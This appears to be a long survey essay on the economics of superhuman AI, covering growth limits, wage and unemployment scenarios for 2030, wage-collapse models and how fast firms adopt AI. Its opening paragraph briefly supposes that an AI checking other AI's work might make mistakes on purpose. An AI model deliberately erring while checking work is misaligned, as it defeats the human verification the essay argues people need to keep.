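*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that growth will depend on how much of AI's work people have time to check. It warns that AI checking AI gives false confidence when the models share blind spots, and that firms that automate junior jobs will stop training the experts who could do the checking. Measured output might then rise sharply even though much of it was worthless. An AI that outperformed people at virtually all cognitive tasks would also be better at finding mistakes, which partly answers this argument.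 But it might make mistakes on purpose, or share a blind spot with the model it was checking, so people could have good reason to keep checking AI's work themselves. How much this would reduce growth depends on how much checking they insist on.

Physical work is the most serious obstacle for anyone who starts from the premise. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If they are right, then under the bottleneck formula the gain from free cognitive work is at most a few times today's output. That would still be the largest economic change in centuries if it came within a generation.

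The reply is that AI would design better robots and learn to control them. AI models can already control robots in simple demonstrations, and progress could be fast. If robots took over half of the work outside the 62.4 percent of tasks that are cognitive, people would still do about 19 percent of all tasks. The gain would rise from 2.7 times to 5.3 times if σ is near 0, and from 7.1 times to 28 times if σ is 0.5.

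But someone has to build the robots, and a design can spread much faster than a machine. If there were a million general-purpose robots and their number doubled every year, it would take ten years to reach a billion. Robots that built other robots might shorten the doubling time, but they would need mines, factories and power stations first. This makes explosive growth within a few years of superhuman AI hard to believe, though it is a weaker argument against explosive growth within a few decades.

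Power generation has also improved far more slowly than computing. Aghion and colleagues note that computing speeds have risen by a factor of about a hundred billion since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient. Carnot's theorem limits how much of a fuel's heat an engine can turn into useful work, and greater intelligence can't change that limit. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) lists energy, land, minerals and computing infrastructure among the things that might stay scarce.

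However, a limit on efficiency doesn't limit how many power plants people or machines can build. At 30 percent growth, the economy doubles every 2.6 years. If energy use rose in proportion, it would be about a thousand times higher after 26 years. Sunlight delivers several thousand times as much energy to the Earth as people now use, so growth at that rate would reach a physical limit within a few decades, but only after the economy had become hundreds of times larger.

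## Estimating the effect on wages and employment

A country's output can double without its workers earning any more, if all the extra income goes to the owners of machines. So besides estimating growth, a forecaster has to work out who receives the extra income and what happens to people while they look for other work after AI takes over their tasks.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, built a model that does both for the United States up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute published the paper, and Anthropic has an interest in what people conclude because it sells AI. But the paper sets out all its equations, and anyone can change the assumptions in an online version. The three scenarios aren't predictions, and the paper attaches no probabilities to them.

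### Six levers

The model sorts workers into two groups: the 62.4 percent in cognitive occupations, and everyone else, such as construction workers. AI directly affects only the cognitive group. These are the main levers, with their values for 2030:

| Lever | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach: share of all work tasks that AI can do or help with | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use: share of that work that people actually do with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
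| Gain: extra productivity where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Automation share: part of this work that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 that AI automates | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Ease of changing occupation: how well a job search works outside one's own group, compared with inside it | 17% | 8% | 4% |

At 17 percent, which matches recent US data, six months of looking for work in the other group are about as effective as one month of looking in one's own. At 4 percent, matching that one month takes about two years. But the extreme scenario also assumes that employers outside cognitive work advertise new jobs faster, which makes it less harsh in that respect.

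Multiplying reach by use gives the share of tasks that involve AI. In the extreme scenario, this is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent of all work tasks, which is almost half of all cognitive work. The share is 12 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the modest one. For mid-2026 it is 1.4 percent, so the extreme scenario requires a 21-fold increase in three and a half years.

The next step resembles Acemoglu's method of multiplying costs by savings. In the substantial scenario, AI makes the economy about 2.9 percent more productive. In the long run workers would get all of this gain, because people can build more machines and competition would bring the return on machines back to normal. By 2030 there hasn't been time for that, so the price of renting capital rises by about 4.5 percent. Capital starts with 40 percent of national income, so this takes 1.8 percentage points of the gain.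 The other 1.1 points go to labour, which has 60 percent of income, so the average wage rises by a little under 2 percent. If capital could expand freely, the average wage would rise by about 5.5 percent.

AI doesn't affect all workers equally. It reduces demand for cognitive workers, many of whom have to move to non-cognitive jobs. Meanwhile, people spend more on things AI can't make, which raises pay for electricians and nursing assistants.

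### Three versions of 2030

| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
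| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The wage figures compare 2030 with AI to 2030 without it, and wages would have grown by about 1.7 percent a year anyway. So in the extreme scenario, cognitive workers earn roughly 6 percent less in 2030 than they did in mid-2026.

The extreme scenario also shows that GDP can grow substantially without raising workers' total pay. GDP is 32.4 percent larger than it would be without AI, but labour's share of it falls from 60 to 45.2 percent. Workers' total pay is therefore almost unchanged (0.452 × 1.324 ≈ 0.6), while income from capital is 81 percent higher. Cognitive occupations lose 31 percent of their total pay, and the other occupations gain nearly the same amount.

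Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would make up the cognitive workers' loss. Without AI, these workers' pay would have been 37.4 percent of GDP. They lose 31 percent of that pay, which is 11.6 percent of GDP without AI, or 8.8 percent of GDP with AI, which is 32.4 percent larger. This is about as much as the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare, its public pension and health programmes for older people. The country could afford the transfer, since the economy gains nearly three times what cognitive workers lose. But no government has ever made transfers of this size in response to a new technology, and Korinek and colleagues point out that American regions hurt by Chinese imports mostly went uncompensated.

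### Scarce capital and flexible pay

Two assumptions that have little to do with AI can reverse these results. One is how much the capital stock grows when the price of renting capital rises. In the main version, it grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in that price. If it grows by only 1 percent, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.2 percent lower than without AI, instead of 9.7 percent higher. If capital expands without limit at the old price, the average wage is 30 percent higher.

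The main value is somewhat optimistic. Korinek and colleagues concede that it is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They defend it by arguing that much of the new capital is computing equipment, which investors worldwide finance and builders finish within a year or two. That is plausible for data centres, but less so for the vans and workshops that a former office worker would need in a new trade.

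The other assumption is how quickly employers cut pay. In the main version, half the gap between the actual cognitive wage and the wage that would give everyone a job closes each year. In the extreme scenario, if pay adjusts at once, cognitive wages end up 42 percent lower than without AI, but unemployment is 3.1 percent, which is below normal. If pay hardly adjusts, cognitive wages end up 2.8 percent higher than without AI, but 24 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed.

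A forecast of mass unemployment depends partly on assumptions about how employers set pay. Employers rarely cut the pay of people they keep, which suggests that AI would lead to layoffs. But displaced workers who find new jobs often accept 10 to 20 percent less, which suggests that it would also lower wages. Even if unemployment is low in 2030, AI may have harmed office workers by reducing their pay, so researchers would need to check pay as well.

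Compensating workers can be harder when AI is less powerful. If AI replaces many people but saves little money, many people lose and there is little gain to compensate them with. Korinek and colleagues also combine the AI from the substantial scenario with the automation share, slow job changes and lack of new tasks from the extreme scenario, and make capital scarce. GDP is still 7.2 percent higher, but compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain, compared with a little over a third in the main version of the extreme scenario.

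### What Americans expect

The team also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. It asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030. Just over half expected it to run a small online business profitably with no employees by then. Thirty-nine percent expected it to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, and 40 percent said it never would. The median answers for how much AI would be used (40 percent of what it can do) and how much time it would save (about a third) were close to the substantial scenario. Respondents expected a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation.

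Korinek and colleagues then ran the model on each person's answers, using only the 3,259 people who answered every item. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6 percent, very close to the substantial scenario. The unemployment figure comes from the model, because the survey didn't ask people what unemployment rate they expected. The results are close to the substantial scenario partly because the team used that scenario's values for everything the survey didn't cover, such as new tasks.

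People in cognitive occupations gave conflicting answers, which casts doubt on the figure for reach. Their answers about the eight tasks typically implied that 71 percent of cognitive work would be within AI's reach by 2030, but when asked about their own working hours, they said 27 percent. Either people underestimate the threat to themselves or, as the earlier section on jobs would suggest, they know about parts of their work that no list of tasks includes. Using 27 percent would lower reach for the whole economy to about 17 percent, below even the modest scenario.

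### What the model leaves out

Some of the omissions make the results too optimistic. The model leaves out the further job losses that can follow when people who lose their jobs spend less. It assumes that a laid-off analyst who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full wage from the first day. It also assumes that everyone within a group earns the same, so the averages don't show differences between a senior lawyer and a payroll clerk.

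Other omissions make the estimated changes too small. Faster research adds less than 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030, and the model's assumptions make explosive growth impossible. AI also never learns to do physical work in the model. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they don't model rapid progress in robotics, which would threaten the jobs that displaced office workers are supposed to move into.

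Even the extreme scenario falls well short of the premise. It assumes that AI could be used for about 80 percent of cognitive work, and that people use it for only 60 percent of that. Where AI does the work alone, it costs a little under half as much as a person. If AI could outperform people at virtually all cognitive tasks, and firms used it for them, both percentages would be much higher, and the cost could well be lower.

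The same equations give a rough idea of what would happen then. Suppose AI does all cognitive work alone, still at a little under half the human cost, nobody invents new cognitive tasks, and every displaced worker has found other work. Under the paper's main assumption about capital, output per worker is 2.4 times what it would be without AI, but the average wage is 16 percent lower. If capital expands freely at the old price, output is 4.1 times as large and the average wage is 2.4 times as high. The technology is the same in both cases, so the premise, even with full adoption, isn't enough to tell whether wages would rise or fall.

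### The race between automation and capital

According to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a summary of a talk by Korinek, no economic law requires technology to create jobs. New machines have raised wages and created jobs for two centuries, as people often point out in answer to such worries, but they did so because human labour was scarce, and that could change.

In the model from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. Automating a task raises output and wages because plentiful machines can now do what only scarce people could do before. But it also crowds people into fewer tasks, which lowers wages. The first effect is stronger early on and the second later outweighs it, so wages rise and then fall.

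In one example, a country has ten times as much capital as labour. Wages rise until machines can do a little over 80 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent, reaching their lowest point when machines can do 91 percent of tasks. The wage trend at 80 percent gives no sign of this fall. Only people can do the remaining 9 percent of tasks, but there are now enough workers for those tasks that an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine.

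Saving and investment can reverse the fall. If the country builds more machines, labour becomes scarce again and wages recover. This is the race between automation and capital, and its result depends on how fast people run out of tasks. With the values Korinek and Suh chose, capital can eventually grow by 18 percent a year. Their formulas then give these long-run results, provided that some tasks always remain:

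| Yearly fall in the share of tasks left to people | Long-run growth in wages per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after a fall |

Faster automation helps wages up to a point, beyond which it hurts them. This pattern is important, but the exact numbers mean little, since no country's capital has grown by 18 percent a year for long.

If machines eventually do *every* task, wages collapse no matter how much people save. In a simulation where full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. With the paper's starting values, the wage falls to about 36 percent of its initial level, which is what workers in this model would earn without any machines. It falls this far because workers' scarcity no longer gives them a share of what the machines produce.

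Another of the simulations is closer to the premise, which covers only cognitive tasks. In it, machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, but a long tail remains that they can't do. Wages collapse at first and begin to recover around the ninth year, when enough capital has accumulated. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains that wages can fall when automation moves too fast, even if it never becomes complete. A worker who was 58 at the start would probably retire before seeing much of the recovery.

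Korinek and Suh also look at ways to keep labour scarce. People might insist on human judges and priests even if machines could do their work, and with enough such jobs wages could keep growing. Slowing automation could also help workers a great deal, but the economy would give up a growing share of output.

### Wages tied to the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from a stronger assumption than the premise. AI can do all valuable work, including physical work, if someone supplies enough computing power, and the supply of computing power grows without limit. (Restrepo, an economist at Yale, discloses a seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.)

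Wages in this world stay above zero because computing power costs money. Suppose that the computing needed for an hour of an accountant's work rents for $20. An employer would never pay the accountant more than $20 an hour, but would pay a little less, since that frees the computing for other work. The wage depends on what it costs to replace the worker and no longer on how rich the economy is. As computing power expands, output grows but wages don't, so labour's share of income tends to zero.

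Catalini and colleagues predict a similar ceiling on pay for any task whose results people can measure, however much prestige or training it involves. They expect better pay for those who check AI's work and accept liability for it.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, and AI ends up doing all of it. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or live performance, doesn't have to expand, and people may keep some of it forever. Restrepo calls this an "intriguing possibility" for much of today's work, but Fortune (2026) reported it as a claim that most human work won't be automated. The outcome also isn't very good for the people who keep that work, since firms would employ them only because their pay was below the cost of the computing that could replace them.

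The labour share could take a long time to get near zero. The human brain performs roughly 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, by the estimates Restrepo cites, and all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. Even at the lowest estimate for the brain, eight billion people have about 80,000 times as much computing power as the machines. But present-day AI agents seem to need far less computing power than a brain has. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million advanced agents at once. The upper figure is about the size of the American workforce, although an agent can't yet do everything a worker does.

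Physical work might take longer to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends the analysis to a world where moving and handling things takes far more computing than reasoning does. People could then keep doing essential physical tasks for a long time, and the labour share would stay above zero as long as they did.

How computing power becomes available also affects workers' wages. If AI can do a job long before there is enough computing power to make using it worthwhile, wages change gradually. If computing power is plentiful and each software advance takes effect immediately, workers lose income suddenly, one occupation at a time. Workers whose jobs have not yet been automated might earn a large premium until those jobs are automated too.

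### Does comparative advantage protect people?

Economists have an old argument, based on comparative advantage, that people will always have work. Two countries gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because each can concentrate on what it gives up least to produce. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin apply this argument to people and AI, using the comparison of humans to ants. Even a vastly superior AI has limited time, so it could gain by leaving some tasks to people. They suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of this argument.

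For example, suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 contracts or 20 lesson plans, and a person can write one of either. The AI gives up five contracts for every lesson plan it writes, but the person gives up only one. Both therefore do better if the person writes lesson plans and trades them for contracts, so the person has work even though the AI is better at both tasks.

But an hour of the person's work saves the AI only three minutes. If the AI rents for $60 an hour, the person can earn at most $3 an hour. If the rent falls to $6, the person can earn at most 30 cents, even though their comparative advantage hasn't changed. Comparative advantage guarantees that trade is worthwhile, but it sets no lower limit on wages.

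The rent is also falling quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance on tests of maths, science and games of skill has fallen by a factor of about 13 each year since 2023. At that rate, the $20 cap on the accountant's pay would fall to about $1.50 after one year and 12 cents after two.

How much a wage of 12 cents can buy depends on prices. If computing produces everything, goods get cheaper as computing does, and 12 cents might buy as much as $20 did before. Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't end up poorer, because they could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. They would never have to accept less than that outside the zone. This argument works if computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs land and energy, workers have to outbid the AI economy for them.

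### Below subsistence

*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025), an essay for Epoch AI, addresses that weakness. AI that can replace people in every task would in effect add a huge number of workers. With many more workers for the same amount of land and machinery, each one adds less to output, and wages fall. This kept most people close to subsistence for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution, because the population grew faster than farming improved.

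In those days wages couldn't stay below what a worker needed to live, because people would die and labour would become scarce again. With AI, wages can settle too low for anyone to survive on if an AI worker needs less energy than a person needs from food. Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

The essay uses a standard production function in which the wage is proportional to L^(a−1) × K^b, where L is labour (people and AI together), K is capital, and a and b measure how much each contributes. If a is 0.6 and capital stays fixed, ten times as much labour lowers the wage by 60 percent. A fall of 95 percent would take about 1,800 times as much labour. Such an increase is conceivable because anyone can copy the software onto a new chip, but capital is unlikely to stay fixed while that happens.

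Scarce land lowers wages much less in the same formula. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold and land contributes 5 percent, the wage falls by only 29 percent, and a 41 percent improvement in technology would cancel the fall. Barnett accepts that improvements in technology could outweigh the effect of scarce land for many years, but argues that they must eventually run into physical limits. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year would multiply output by 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This argument is convincing for the very distant future but has little bearing on the next 20 years. The one-in-three estimate makes more sense if it reflects a concern that capital will be scarce, or that land and energy are much harder to do without than the formula assumes.

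Korinek and Suh find a stronger effect over a shorter period. When their mildest scenario includes a fixed resource, such as minerals, that receives 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years. After 25 years labour is no longer scarce, even though people always have some tasks left.

### The assumption that divides them

These economists mostly agree about what AI does to labour but disagree about what happens to the price of the other things people need to work, such as machines, buildings, land and energy. If AI makes production cheaper and none of those prices rises, workers must receive the gain. Wages can fall only if the owners of another scarce input take more than the whole gain.

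| Argument | What is scarce besides human labour | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Restrepo | Computing power | Workers as a group earn at least as much as before, but a vanishing share of income |
| Korinek and Suh | Capital, until people have saved enough | They rise if capital keeps up, and collapse if machines do every task |
| Comparative advantage | The AI's time | People keep some work, at any wage |
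| Barnett | Capital at first, later land and energy | They could fall below subsistence |

Restrepo's reassurance is weaker than it looks because the economy it uses for comparison has workers but no computing power or other machines. Today's wages depend heavily on the lorries, buildings and equipment that people work with, so a guarantee that workers will earn at least what they could produce without any capital offers them little protection. That guarantee is compatible with the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, where wages drop to exactly that level.

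Forecasters can therefore watch returns on capital, rents and electricity prices as well as AI itself. If these stay near normal while firms automate a lot of work, the optimistic models are a better guide. If AI companies outbid everyone else for power, land and construction workers, part of the gain is already going to the suppliers of those scarce resources. Construction workers would benefit at least until robots could replace them.

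Low wages don't have to mean poverty, because people can have other income. In *Life after work*, a post on the blog of the AI company Mechanize, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people vastly better off even as wages collapse, partly through income from investments. Whether that happens depends on who owns the investments and what governments do. In the extreme scenario for 2030, a laid-off office worker with no savings would receive none of the 81 percent rise in capital income unless someone transferred some of it to them.

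## Judging how fast firms and institutions would change

For Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario to come true, the share of work tasks that involve AI would have to grow 21-fold in three and a half years. Better AI models alone wouldn't be enough, because firms would also have to buy the models and reorganize their work. The spread of a technology from first availability to ordinary use is called diffusion, and it can take much longer than inventing the technology.

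### Four clocks

A forecast such as "AI will transform accounting by 2029" could refer to any of four dates. It helps to imagine a separate clock for each:

| Clock | It stops when | In a factory switching to electricity | In an accounts office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The technology works | A motor can drive machinery | An AI model reads invoices accurately in a test |
| Product | Someone sells it in a usable form | Power companies sell current | Software links the model to the firm's accounts |
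| Purchase | Organisations buy it | The owner replaces the steam engine | The firm subscribes |
| Reorganisation | They have rearranged work around it | Every machine has its own motor and a new position | The software pays routine invoices, and clerks handle only disputes |

In his World Bank talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses almost the same division. His example of a product is an AI code editor, and his example of early adoption is individuals using AI to make simple apps.

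People often quote evidence about the speed of one kind of change as if it applied to another. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but hardly any company can have reorganised around it in that time. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a starker example. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users tried them on any given day.

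That example also shows how easy it is to assume that users need years to change their habits when they actually need a better product. Use of the thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically.

### Why electric factories took forty years

According to the economic historian Paul David, electricity did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion from the shaft to each machine. At first, owners who bought electricity replaced the engine but kept the shafts and belts, so they gained little.

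The large gains came from putting a separate electric motor on each machine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how American industry made this change between 1880 and 1930 and got more output from the same capital and labour. Machines no longer had to stand where a shaft could reach them, so owners could arrange them in the order of the work. Owners also had to change how they hired, trained and supervised people, which they could learn to do only by trying. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the jump in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War to this new kind of factory.

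*The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David's explanation that owners waited to switch to electricity because it was unprofitable to replace factories that still worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old steam factory costs $100 to run for each batch of goods. A new electric factory costs $80 a batch to run, plus $30 a batch to pay for the building and machines. The owner has already paid for the steam factory, so keeping it costs $100 a batch while replacing it costs $110, and it makes sense to wait.

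A new firm has to pay for a factory whether it uses steam or electricity. Steam would cost it $130 a batch and electricity $110, so it chooses electricity. But it can't undercut the old firms, which can keep selling at $100 until their buildings wear out. Competition therefore does little to speed up the change when the new technology is only moderately better.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

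In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to follow this pattern. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They argue that benefits and harms arise when people use AI, and that people, organisations and laws change at a limited speed however good the models become. Their forecast therefore doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down.

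They expect the slowest change where mistakes have serious consequences and developers can't simulate the real world. AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, surpassed people at chess in a few hours. Self-driving cars also improve through repeated practice, but this has taken more than two decades because each round of practice puts cars on real roads, and safety limits how many cars a developer can add at a time. Research that needs experiments on people, such as testing drugs or economic policies, has a similar limit.

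Ordinary offices face milder obstacles. Much of the knowledge in an organisation isn't written down, so an AI can't learn it from documents, and privacy concerns may stop a firm from sharing the documents it has. Developers may therefore have to solve these problems separately in each industry, or even each company. The hardest changes are those that need agreement from many parties. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the harm the delay causes.

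Part of the essay is out of date. In April 2025 it described AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's researchers now using agents for tasks that take several days. But the obstacles are weakest in software, where programmers can test the results, undo mistakes and work without a licence, so rapid change there doesn't refute a theory about hospitals and courts.

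*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts many of the points about slow diffusion but argues that the essay it answers understates how far AI could change what it means to be human. AI could spread slowly and still have profound effects. Electricity, for example, took decades to spread but changed daily life almost completely.

A more serious problem is that Narayanan and Kapoor concede, in a footnote to the guide, that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. But their main argument is that the limits lie outside the AI, and if so, self-improvement shouldn't make much difference. The concession makes sense only if a sufficiently capable AI could weaken those limits. In November 2026, they and Rishi Bommasani again argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change will set the pace.

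### Counting the firms that use AI

Published figures for AI adoption in the United States range from under a fifth to more than three-quarters. Most come from competent surveys that measure different things.

The Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed about 117,000 responses from the winter of 2025–26 and found that 18 percent of firms used AI, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. The weighted figure is higher because large firms, though few, are more likely to use AI. For example, if nine firms have ten employees each, a tenth has 210, and only the tenth uses AI, then 10 percent of firms use AI but 70 percent of employees work at a firm that does.

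*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen 2026), compares the Census figures with two other surveys, one of workers about their own use and one of senior executives about their firms. Private companies also publish figures from their own customers. Ramp, which handles business payments, measures the share of its customers that paid for an AI product during the month (Benaich 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*).

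| Source | What it counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that used AI in any business function | Winter 2025–26 | 18% |
| Census Bureau | The same, weighted by employees | Winter 2025–26 | 32% |
| Survey of workers | People who use generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Survey of executives | The same as the weighted Census figure, as executives report it | November 2025 | 78% |
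| Ramp | Customers that paid for AI that month | September 2026 | 55.9% |

Allen thinks the gap between 18 and 78 percent exists mainly because the surveys sample and weight firms differently. The figures from Bonney and colleagues suggest that weighting explains less than a quarter of the gap, since it raises the Census figure only from 18 to 32 percent. Differences in the questions and in who answers them probably explain most of the rest. The Census Bureau originally asked only about AI in producing goods or services, and Allen suggests that respondents may still think trivial uses don't count. Executives may feel pressure to report that their firm uses AI.

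The Census figures probably also miss some use by individual workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* estimates that 41 percent of employment is at firms where workers use AI for their tasks, but the survey of workers found that 41 percent of workers use generative AI. If both numbers were right and covered the same workforce, every employee at those firms would have to use generative AI.

FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reported that more than half of all businesses were paying for AI. That figure apparently came from Ramp's customers, who aren't typical of American businesses. The Census figure for the same month was about 24 percent.

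Changes in survey wording have also caused confusion. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that the Census figure rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025, then jumped to about 18 percent when the bureau began asking about any business function. Joining the two series shows a surge in adoption that never happened. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that an executive order led the bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI" in October 2026. The new wording made little difference to the answers. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026) lists 24.6 percent in the last survey with the old wording, then 24.2 and 25.0 percent in the next two.

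The newest figure, 25.0 percent, covers the two weeks to November 1. Between mid-November 2025 and early October 2026, while the survey question's wording stayed the same, the share rose from 17.3 to 24.6 percent, and the odds that a firm used AI rose by 56 percent. If the odds keep growing at that rate, half of American firms will use AI by the end of 2028 and 90 percent by 2033. That would be several times faster than factory electrification, though a firm counts as using AI if it used it for anything in the past two weeks, which is much easier than rewiring a factory.

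The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who run the survey of workers, found that generative AI had also spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. About 40 percent of American adults used it within two years of the first mass-market product. The internet reached about 20 percent in two years, and the personal computer in three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a computer was expensive while a chatbot is often free, and that the comparison leaves out how many hours people spend using each. Both objections are fair, and the finding is good evidence only that people now start using a new technology sooner, not that they reorganise their work sooner.

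Most organisations do seem to be at an early stage of reorganisation, and many that use AI resemble the factory owners who bought a motor and kept the belts. In Allen's data, only 12 percent of workers used generative AI every day or nearly every day of the previous week. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that they used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Among AI-using firms in a Census Bureau survey, 57 percent used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions listed. Sales and marketing was the most common, while production and distribution were among the least common.

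### Could superhuman AI install itself?

When factories adopted electric motors, people had to work out the new layout, write new procedures and train the workers. A superhuman AI could do most of the equivalent work in an office. It could interview staff about whatever nobody had written down, connect the firm's software and coach employees through the change. OpenAI already sends engineers to do this work for customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. Skilled engineers are scarce, but only computing power would limit the number of copies of an AI model.

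A firm might not need to reorganise first. The AI Amodei describes has all the tools of a remote employee, so companies that know how to work with remote contractors could give it the same accounts and instructions. The motor, by contrast, could not operate the old machines by itself. Redesigning the firm could bring further gains later, but many jobs could change before then.

New firms could move faster still, because they have no old procedures to replace. Allen cites research that found a sudden jump in AI-related business formation in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms use AI more. If these firms have much lower costs, they will also force older ones to change faster. In the factory example, suppose the running cost of the electric factory drops from $80 to $60 a batch. A batch then costs $90 including the building, which is less than the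 $100 it costs just to run the old factory, so the old firm must replace a working factory or lose its customers.

This is probably the best argument that AI will break the historical pattern, and it depends on how much money AI saves. Old firms would probably change slowly if AI cut their total costs by only a few percent, but someone who accepts the premise of superhuman AI and also expects it to be cheap should expect many of them to be forced to change quickly.

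Narayanan and Kapoor find that AI tends to speed up parts of a process that earlier software had already made efficient, while regulation or other outside constraints keep the bottlenecks slow. In law and scientific research, competitors may also use the extra productivity against each other. If both sides in a lawsuit can write ten times as many documents, the case doesn't necessarily end any sooner. These are good reasons to doubt that faster work always produces faster results, but a cheap new law firm could still take clients from an expensive old one.

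### Liability, trust and consent

A new firm can start without old machinery but must still follow the law. A clinic that relies on AI needs the same licences as an old hospital and someone who will pay if a patient is harmed. Narayanan and Kapoor list malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices among the safeguards against doctors using AI recklessly. An AI could write a perfect application for approval in a second without speeding up the regulator's decision.

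Regulated industries are not the last to adopt AI. In the survey to October 4, 27.6 percent of health care and social assistance businesses used it, three percentage points more than businesses overall. In May, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share at 33.9 percent in finance and insurance and around 14 percent in retail, which has far fewer rules.

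Regulation seems to affect what firms use AI for more than whether they buy it. According to the guide by Narayanan and Kapoor, an American Medical Association survey found that most doctors were using AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11 percent in 2023. Those figures are old, and AI has improved enormously since, but we still can't tell from an industry's adoption rate how many consequential decisions it has handed over to AI.

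Trust might change more quickly. A superhuman AI could explain its decisions well, and customers can get used to a service in months if it works and costs less, as many did with online banking. However, even a good explanation doesn't show how often a system causes rare harm, so people who need to know that have to wait until enough people have used it.

Consent is the hardest to speed up, because the purpose of some processes is to get people's agreement. A jury has to reach a verdict itself, and voters have to elect a government. If an employer has promised a union not to change certain jobs for three years, even a brilliant reorganisation plan doesn't shorten that period unless the union agrees. Superhuman persuasion might help win agreement, but people might then reasonably doubt whether the agreement was genuine.

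A single date for when AI will transform the economy makes little sense. Marketing, translation and much software work need no licence, and customers can reject a bad result. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that copywriters and translators had already suffered substantial job losses by early 2025. If the premise comes true, work like this could change within a few years. Surgery, air traffic control and criminal trials could take decades, unless the people in charge choose to move faster.

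### Institutions without competitors

The argument for rapid change relies mainly on competitive pressure, since an old accounting firm that refuses to use AI can go bankrupt. Public institutions lack that pressure because a court can't go bankrupt and nobody can start a rival medical licensing board. But an institution with the authority to change its own rules can sometimes do so very quickly, as two cases from October 2026 show.

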